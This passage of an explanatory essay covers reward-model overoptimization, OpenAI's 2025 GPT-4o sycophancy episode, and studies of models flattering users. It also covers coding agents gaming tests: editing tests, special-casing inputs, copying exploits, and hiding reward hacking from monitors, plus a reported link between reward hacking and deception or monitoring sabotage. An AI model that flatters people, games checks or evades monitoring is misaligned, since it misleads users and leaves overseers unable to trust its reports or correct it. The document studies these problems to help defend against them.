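2. The starting model writes two replies to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
3. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices. This is usually another language model, altered so that it gives each reply a single score.
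4. The assistant writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

Step 3 usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))/β))

Here r is the reward model's score and β is the amount of noise in people's choices. If β is 1, a reply with a one-point lead wins 73 percent of the time and one with a three-point lead wins 95 percent. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the person's actual choice. Only differences between scores matter, so the reward model can rank two replies without measuring whether either is good.

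In step 4, training tries to make this as large as possible:

Average reward − λ × KL divergence from the starting model

KL divergence uses the same ratios of new to old probabilities as the chi-squared divergence, but averages their logarithms. A larger λ keeps the assistant closer to the starting model.

This method uses a proxy for another proxy, as Chile's first poverty form did. The reward model stands in for people's choices, and their choices stand in for whether the assistant helped those people.

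### How far developers can push a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when an assistant is optimized against a reward model that imperfectly copies the judgements it was trained on. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in place of human judges. The gold model picked the better reply in 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those choices. They then optimized an assistant against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored its replies.

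They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the assistant writes n replies and the small model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the assistant itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the average gold score:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In these curves, α describes the early gains and β (unrelated to the noise in the Bradley-Terry formula) describes how quickly further optimization undoes them. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

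| Replies to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, picking from 60,000 replies gives a worse result than picking from 10, although the small model's own score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data for up to 1,000 replies, and the curve then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The curves imply that the whole gain disappears at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

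Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small models did little better than guessing. The KL penalty, though popular, did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, so it worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

One example from Gao and colleagues shows the weakness of treating a model's scores as the truth. The assistant was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The small model's top-rated reply out of 10 was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The top-rated reply out of 100 was a passage about a tornado. The small model scored it much higher than the sponge, but the gold model scored it at −0.34. The top-rated reply out of 30,000 described a pothole, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, higher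 than the sponge. The gold model is therefore flawed too, and the experiment can't show what happens when human judgements are also wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as its main limitation.

Some developers now train the assistant directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this method follows the same general curve as reinforcement learning, with another language model judging quality. Correcting for the length of replies did not eliminate over-optimization, so excessive length is not the only problem.

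The newer work also explains how much preference data matters, which Gao and colleagues could not describe with a simple rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the achievable gain by only about 41 percent. A developer with a million comparisons can also allow about twice as much divergence as one with a thousand before it stops helping. This formula levels off rather than falling, so it shows when further optimization becomes useless but not how much harm it does.

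### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

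OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", and that the thumbs signal probably made the sycophancy worse.

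A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret. A user whose bad plan the assistant has just praised may give a thumbs-up, then regret the plan a month later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The company had several chances to notice the problem before release:

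| Check | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results |
| Live test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | None in the release process |

The expert testers did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to act on their vague unease or on the good numbers, and it released the model because users had responded well. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

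The live test was a weak check because it measured much the same things that OpenAI had trained the model to improve. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. A model trained to win more thumbs-up should do well on these measures whether it has become more helpful or more flattering. Only the testers judged the model's behaviour separately, and OpenAI set their doubts aside because nobody could quantify them. OpenAI's published principles already discouraged sycophancy, but no release test measured it, so a violation was easy to miss.

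OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the evidence is only qualitative and the live tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, and to give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction. These measures are sensible, especially letting a tester's doubts stop a release. But neither account gives figures or separates the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes, so the episode is better evidence about OpenAI's checks than about how much harm thumbs data does by itself.

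### Do people prefer flattery that serves them badly?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this with 2,405 Americans. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. One set of questions came from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had decided that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

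The study is widely known for finding that AI affirms users 49 percent more often than people do. The 49 appears to be an average of percentage-point differences: 48 for everyday advice, 51 for the Reddit posts and 47 for statements about harmful acts. It can't be an ordinary percentage increase, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero. The researchers chose only posts where the community had blamed the poster, so any disagreement with the community counted as flattery. Testing the models on posts where the community had cleared the poster would show how much of the 51 percent was flattery and how much was poor judgement.

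In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model was randomly instructed to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The quoted wording comes from an earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). The table compares people's ratings afterwards, mostly on a scale from 1 to 7.

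| Rating | Difference when the AI approved |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been right | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −0.49 (10%) |
| Quality of the AI's replies | +0.46 (9%) |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.61 (13%) |

In experiments with invented disputes, people read a reply and then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Of those who read a flattering reply, 50 percent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who read a critical one. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

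This is strong evidence that an AI's verdict affects how people see a dispute, but it doesn't isolate the effect of flattery. The study had no neutral AI, so the gap could come partly from the critical AI making people doubt themselves. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the disputes discussed in the live conversations, so some people who became less willing to apologize may have had nothing to apologize for. The preference for flattery was also fairly mild, with people rating an AI that called their behaviour unjustified only 9 percent lower than one that took their side.

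In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering AI, a challenging one, and a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. The AIs were unlabeled and appeared in random order. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the flattering one. They mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

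Another experiment followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with the flattering AI kept rating its conversations as more helpful and felt increasingly understood by it. But by the end they were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral AI (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. The difference is small and self-reported, but it's a problem for OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Satisfaction with the assistant stayed high for all three weeks, and the harm appeared only when Ibrahim and colleagues asked about people's social lives. Approval was an unreliable guide to accuracy in the Indonesian villages too, even though the villagers had not been flattered.

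### What the comparison data reward

If people like flattery, the comparisons used to train reward models should favour it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked three large collections of comparisons, using a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On a test set of 299 replies, the model's grades matched the majority verdict of three human graders 92 percent of the time.

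| Collection | Who compared the replies | Preferred reply more agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | Gap | Gap for wrong claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | paid workers acting as users | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

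In the remaining cases, the two replies were equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right, so the results only partly support the claim that people reward flattery. The preference also depended on who compared the replies and what the developer asked them to do. In the last column, visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly favoured agreement with wrong claims about morals or relationships, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured disagreement.

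A small preference in the data can still matter after training. When the HH-RLHF replies differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one 59 percent of the time. That corresponds to an average reward difference of about 0.35 points under the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1. Some of this difference probably reflects other good qualities of the agreeable replies. But a reward model that learned a general bonus for agreement would reward the assistant for agreeing with everyone, including people who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train an assistant on the data to test this.

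### Measuring flattery in newer models

If a test counted only how often an assistant agrees, an assistant that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score. The Meta researchers therefore wrote 3,298 messages that invite agreement, labelled how well founded the claim in each message was, and counted agreement only when the claim did not warrant it. The rate of this inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 percent across 14 models, so developers can evidently reduce it a great deal.

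They then placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before each message, as an assistant with a memory might. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone did not explain the increase. The profiles and messages were artificial, so the rates are weak evidence of how often flattery occurs in ordinary use.

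This complicates another promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o episode, to give users more personalization and a choice of personalities. Assistants seem to agree more readily with users they have more information about, and most people in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues chose the flattering personality when given the choice. Still, a user might sensibly ask for blunter replies.

An assistant can also overcorrect for sycophancy. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its Claude Sonnet 5 model was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Tracking both is useful because a developer who measured only sycophancy could keep reducing it after the assistant had become unpleasant and unhelpful.

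### Rubrics in place of approval

Developers can rely less on people's reactions by writing down what a good reply should do. Anthropic has a written constitution for its models, and OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec. A more detailed version is a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular request. Another language model, the grader, decides which criteria a reply meets, and the reward is

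(weights of good features present + weights of bad features avoided) / total weight

Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for stating the correct dose, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor and 2 for not recommending an unproven remedy. A reply that does everything except explain when to see a doctor earns 7 of the 10 points, a score of 0.7. If a careless grader accepts "take care of yourself" as that explanation, the score rises to 1.

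Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how often this happens. They trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak grader or a strong one. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the grader had newly accepted and counted how many a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
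|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, most of the model's apparent gains late in training were therefore false. Its performance on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The graders made ordinary mistakes. They accepted answers that met half of a criterion, gave credit for things the reply had only implied, or passed replies that were only on the right general topic.

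A better grader fixes only part of the problem. Even with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges who didn't use it preferred the model from before training. The replies had become more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. The rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of particular content, so training did little to discourage including too much. More careful grading cannot make up for criteria missing from the rubric, which resembles the theorem about proxies that omit something people value.

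A rubric can also reintroduce flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write rubrics for attractive qualities without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate" users' views, and the rubric for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

They trained a small model on rubrics for 20 such qualities, and on opposite rubrics that played each quality down. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 percent under the original rubrics, 36.9 percent under the opposite ones, and 37.9 percent under a neutral grader. The gap was small, but it grew throughout training and was in the same direction for all 20 qualities. However, the researchers had picked qualities they expected to cause trouble, and 20 chosen at random had effects in both directions. The result therefore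 shows that a kind-sounding rubric can teach flattery, but it doesn't show that rubrics usually do.

Researchers have proposed several fixes. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in a rubric and corrects them before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so that the model never trains twice on exactly the same rubric. It also grades replies with a second, stronger judge and treats a widening gap between the two judges' scores as a sign that the model is exploiting the first.

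That warning sign fails if both judges share a weakness, just as two measures of medical need can share one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy among the biases of such judges, so a model that becomes more flattering could raise both scores. To detect this, developers need a measure that doesn't depend on whether a reply pleases its judge, such as whether people who took the advice were better off a month later.

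## Coding agents: passing tests in place of working software

Developers who train coding models can run the code, so they don't have to rely on a judge who might be flattered. An automated test is a short program that calls a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. A coding agent is a model that edits files and runs commands until it finishes a task. In training, its reward usually depends on whether its code passes the tests.

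### Why developers reward passing tests

Tests are easy to obtain because programmers have already written so many, often submitting them along with bug fixes. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), by the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, describes how to turn these tests into training tasks automatically.

1. Take a fix that a software project has accepted, and separate it from the tests that came with it.
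2. Restore the software to its state before the fix.
3. Confirm that the tests fail on the old version and pass on the fixed one.
4. Give an agent the old version and a description of the bug, and reward it if its own fix passes the tests.

The same tests can then score any number of attempts without a human reviewer. Running them is far faster than having a person read the code, though *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) calls the time it takes an important bottleneck in training agents.

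Tests depend on somebody's choice of what to check, though they look objective because anyone who runs them should get the same result. The Qwen Team found some tests that checked something unrelated to the written request, and others that counted a programmer's typo as the correct output.

Suppose a developer asks for a function that identifies leap years and tests it on 2000, 2023 and 2024. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. Three different programs pass every test:

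| Program | Three tests | 1900 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the full rule | pass | right | right |
| Accepts any year divisible by 4 | pass | wrong | right |
| Accepts only 2000 and 2024 | pass | right | wrong |

All three programs earn the same reward. The second contains an ordinary mistake, while the third only stores the answers to the tests. Researchers call the third program's behaviour reward hacking, which here means exploiting flaws in the grading to get a passing score. An extra test for 1900 would catch the second program and miss the third. *Countdown-Code* (2026) accordingly warns that passing the visible tests and failing hidden ones is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking.

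### Comparing tests with human review

Maintainers' decisions are a more trusted measure of good code than test results. Maintainers are the programmers responsible for a project, and they review each proposed change, or patch, and decide whether to merge it into the software. When passing the tests is the proxy, the inclusion error is the share of passing patches that maintainers would not merge.

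METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has made this comparison twice. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and METR's staff judged whether its patches were ready to merge. In the second study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers to review patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real bugs. The patches came from five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

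| | 2025 study | 2026 study | 2026 study, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that passed the tests | 38% | 56% | 56% |
| Attempts ready to merge | none of 15 reviewed | 21% | 32% |
| Inclusion error | 4 of 4 | 63% | 43% |

The 2026 percentages are calculated from METR's counts of passing patches and the average gaps it reports. METR itself puts the adjusted result at roughly half of the passing patches.

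The adjustment is necessary because the maintainers' judgments were an imperfect reference measure. When METR gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68 percent, so METR divided the agents' merge rate by 0.68. The division is reasonable if maintainers wrongly reject good patches from people and from agents equally often. If they also accept some bad patches, the true inclusion error is higher.

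The 2025 result is much weaker because only four of the reviewed patches had passed the tests. Even if half of all passing patches were ready to merge, a sample of four would contain no mergeable patches about 6 percent of the time. The study still shows what the tests left out. All four patches lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation, while only one had a fault in its core functionality. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make such a patch ready to merge, compared with 1.3 hours for the original programmers to do a whole task.

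This gap exists because the tests omitted things that maintainers care about. Exploitation can't explain it, since the agent never saw the tests and METR excluded the runs in which the agent found the original solution online. Large, long-lived projects also have unusually strict standards, so the inclusion error would probably be lower for a script that someone plans to run once.

The gap also does not show that agents cannot write acceptable code, because they got only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. The 2026 study also found that test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than merge rates, but among models that were the best available when released, the difference was too uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

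The models in both studies are now more than a year old. The software vendor Hyrax (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8 percent on the easier part of FrontierCode, a benchmark that grades whether patches could be merged. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a June 2026 audit of the same model by the coding company Cursor, in which an AI auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out in 63 percent of its successes on another benchmark. Those patches might be good code, but the score would overstate how well the model can solve a new problem.

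### When the program gets longer

A test suite for a large program can check every feature without checking whether the features work together. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small file reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests combined those features as a real user would, without adding requirements.

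Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but the pass rate of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The largest gap in any run was 21 points on tasks that needed fewer than 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks that needed more than 25,000. In the 100-point case, the program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Giving agents more attempts to improve their code did not reliably close the gap.

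Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. One agent did write a 2,900-line "compiler" that had only memorized the test inputs, but weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if many failures were ordinary mistakes like the one about 1900. The distinction hardly matters to someone who relies on the program, but it affects the remedy, because a more capable model may make fewer mistakes and still exploit tests.

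### Tests that contradict the request

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) isolated exploitation by making the tests wrong on purpose. A task might be to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires the function to report that 7 is not prime. The instructions told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. Any pass therefore meant that the model had followed the test and disobeyed its instructions, so the ideal score was zero.

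ImpossibleBench altered the tests for 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 shorter programming problems so that a model could pass only by violating the task's instructions. One version changed a single expected answer, and the other kept the correct test and added one that contradicted it. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with a changed answer and 54 percent of those with a contradiction, but only 2.9 percent of the shorter problems with a changed answer. Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3 passed about half of the contradictory SWE-bench tasks.

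Some models edited the tests, much as Colombian officials altered families' answers, and others wrote special-case code for the tested inputs. Passing these tests proves that a model broke its instructions, but not that it meant to deceive anyone. Claude Opus 4.1 defended one such change as "backward compatibility", and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. In ordinary work, a test is sometimes a better guide to what a developer wants than a carelessly written request.

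Newer models have mostly done better on problems of this kind. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own evaluations, Claude Mythos Preview exploited the tests in 37.5 percent of impossible coding problems, or 20 percent when told not to. The figures for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45 and 37.5 percent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reported that one version of GPT-5.6 exploited a faulty test 7 percent of the time when working alone. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 trials of a condition in which it had just seen another agent get away with exploiting it. The problems and instructions differ between studies, so these rates are only a rough measure of progress since 2025.

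Models still exploit other evaluations often enough to make the results unreliable. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted exploits as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure reliable.

It is unclear whether greater capability makes exploitation more common. In *ImpossibleBench*, stronger models generally exploited the tests more often, although newer Claude models did so less than an older one. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found no clear trend in its cybersecurity evaluations and concluded that how a developer trains a model has a large influence on how often it exploits them. The differences between companies' models fit that conclusion.

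### What else a model learns

If exploiting a test earns a reward, training makes the model more likely to do it again. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, on conflicts between human instructions and the grader. As training went on, o3 increasingly favoured the grader.

Learning to exploit tests may also lead models to misbehave in other ways. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the kind of training it uses for its own products. As Rogero summarizes it, models that learned to exploit their tests also became much more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who checked only the chats would have thought the problem was solved.

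Agents can also start exploiting tests after seeing other agents do it, without further training. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, which worked on programming problems with one faulty test and were told not to exploit it. Some could see a record of their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted exploit, 94 percent exploited the test, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

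Agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission. Of 68 agents working alone, with no teammate's code to copy, 30 exploited the test when their instructions said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Only 4 of 68 agents in teams did so when the record was empty and their instructions omitted that statement, which is true of most automated grading. But the record also showed agents how to pass, which may be why rejecting an exploit did not stop others from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 exploits, yet 34 percent of the agents who then saw one still exploited the test.

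In networks of 256 agents with one planted exploiter, the share of agents exploiting the test rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. The share stayed at 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty.

These effects are large, but the setting is narrow. Most of the experiments used one model and began with an exploit that Vaid had planted. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an exploit. The behaviour also carried over unevenly to new problems. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted exploit exploited a second faulty test, compared with 32 percent of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 percent, and in the large networks no agent exploited the second problem.

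### Instructions, hidden tests and human review

Clearer instructions are the easiest remedy, but their effect varies widely. On the shorter contradictory problems, telling GPT-5 to stop and report faulty tests cut its exploitation rate from 92 to 1 percent. With the same wording, o3 still exploited the tests 33 percent of the time. On the longer SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 percent. In an earlier METR test that Rogero reproduces, a model exploited a task 80 percent of the time, and adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference.

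Letting models end a task by flagging it for a person worked better on the long tasks. When Zhong and colleagues gave models this option, GPT-5's rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A reward that gives nothing for honestly reporting a faulty test discourages such reports, so developers may need to reward them as well.

Hiding the tests cut successful exploitation almost to zero, because a model can't easily tailor its code to a test it hasn't seen. But it also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks, where tests can clarify what the request left vague. Keeping a poverty formula secret has a similar drawback for honest families. Giving models read-only access to the tests restored the ordinary scores and stopped models from editing the tests, though they could still tailor their code to particular tests.

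AI monitors are cheaper than human reviewers but are unreliable on complex work. In the same study, they caught 86 to 89 percent of exploits on the short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the long ones.

Human review of every patch would cost too much, but a random sample is enough to estimate the inclusion error. If the true error is 40 percent, reviewing 100 passing patches will usually give an estimate within about 10 points of it. Sampling is much worse at finding rare, serious exploits. If 1 patch in 100 contains an exploit, a random sample of 100 will include none of them 37 percent of the time. Reviewers should therefore also check patches that seem suspicious, and keep those results separate from the random sample.

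### Whether to train on the check

A developer with a good exploit detector will be tempted to add it to the reward, so that training discourages whatever it flags. This may reduce exploitation, but it may also teach the model to avoid detection.

| | Exploits | Flagged | Missed | Exploits among unflagged patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check kept out of training | 200 | 160 | 40 | 4.8% |
| Check added, exploits halve | 100 | 10 | 90 | 9.1% |
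| Check added, exploits nearly disappear | 20 | 2 | 18 | 1.8% |

In the second row, training has halved the number of exploits, but a patch that the check has cleared is now about twice as likely to contain one. In the third row, training on the check was clearly worthwhile, even though the check now detects exploits just as poorly as in the second row. The developer sees only that the flags have fallen from 160 to 10 or to 2, which looks like success either way. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs a check that played no part in training.

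Vaid summarizes a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in which a monitor detected reward hacking by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's judgment part of the reward and optimized heavily, the model kept hacking the reward but stopped revealing its intention to do so in its reasoning.

For this reason, METR was reassured that OpenAI had not trained GPT-5.6 Sol against its written reasoning, and that the model's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see. METR said it could become more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because the model might have learned to hide it. This caution is sensible, but it makes a real improvement hard to recognize, so a developer who had fixed the problem would need evidence from somewhere other than the monitors used in training.

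The Qwen Team reports the most encouraging result for monitoring during training. It filtered out tasks with bad tests and penalized suspicious behaviour. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that the model passed through an exploit fell from 28.6 to 0.6 percent, while the share it passed without one rose from 40.2 to 60.5 percent. If these two shares make up the overall pass rate, that rate fell from about 69 to 61 percent, and a company that looked only at the overall rate would have rejected a large improvement.

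But an exploit that the monitor missed would count as a clean pass, so both figures would also improve if the model had learned to evade the monitor. Human review of a sample of the clean passes could show whether it had. The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, and developers must keep rebuilding their checks.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a simple version of the alternative. Its researchers trained small models on an evaluator with known loopholes and kept a stricter one for auditing only. If code that passes the strict evaluator always passes the leaky one too, then

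Inclusion error = (leaky pass rate − strict pass rate) / leaky pass rate

With pass rates of 80 and 60 percent, a quarter of the rewarded programs did not deserve the reward. The developer can track this share during training and stop when it starts to rise.

An audit can gradually lose its value even if its results never enter the reward. If a developer trains 50 versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest failures on the audit, the choice favours versions whose faults the audit misses. This selection has a far weaker effect than training, which adjusts a model thousands of times, but the effect grows with every version the developer discards. A developer can limit it by using one set of hidden tests to choose between versions and saving another, preferably written after training, for the version it plans to release.
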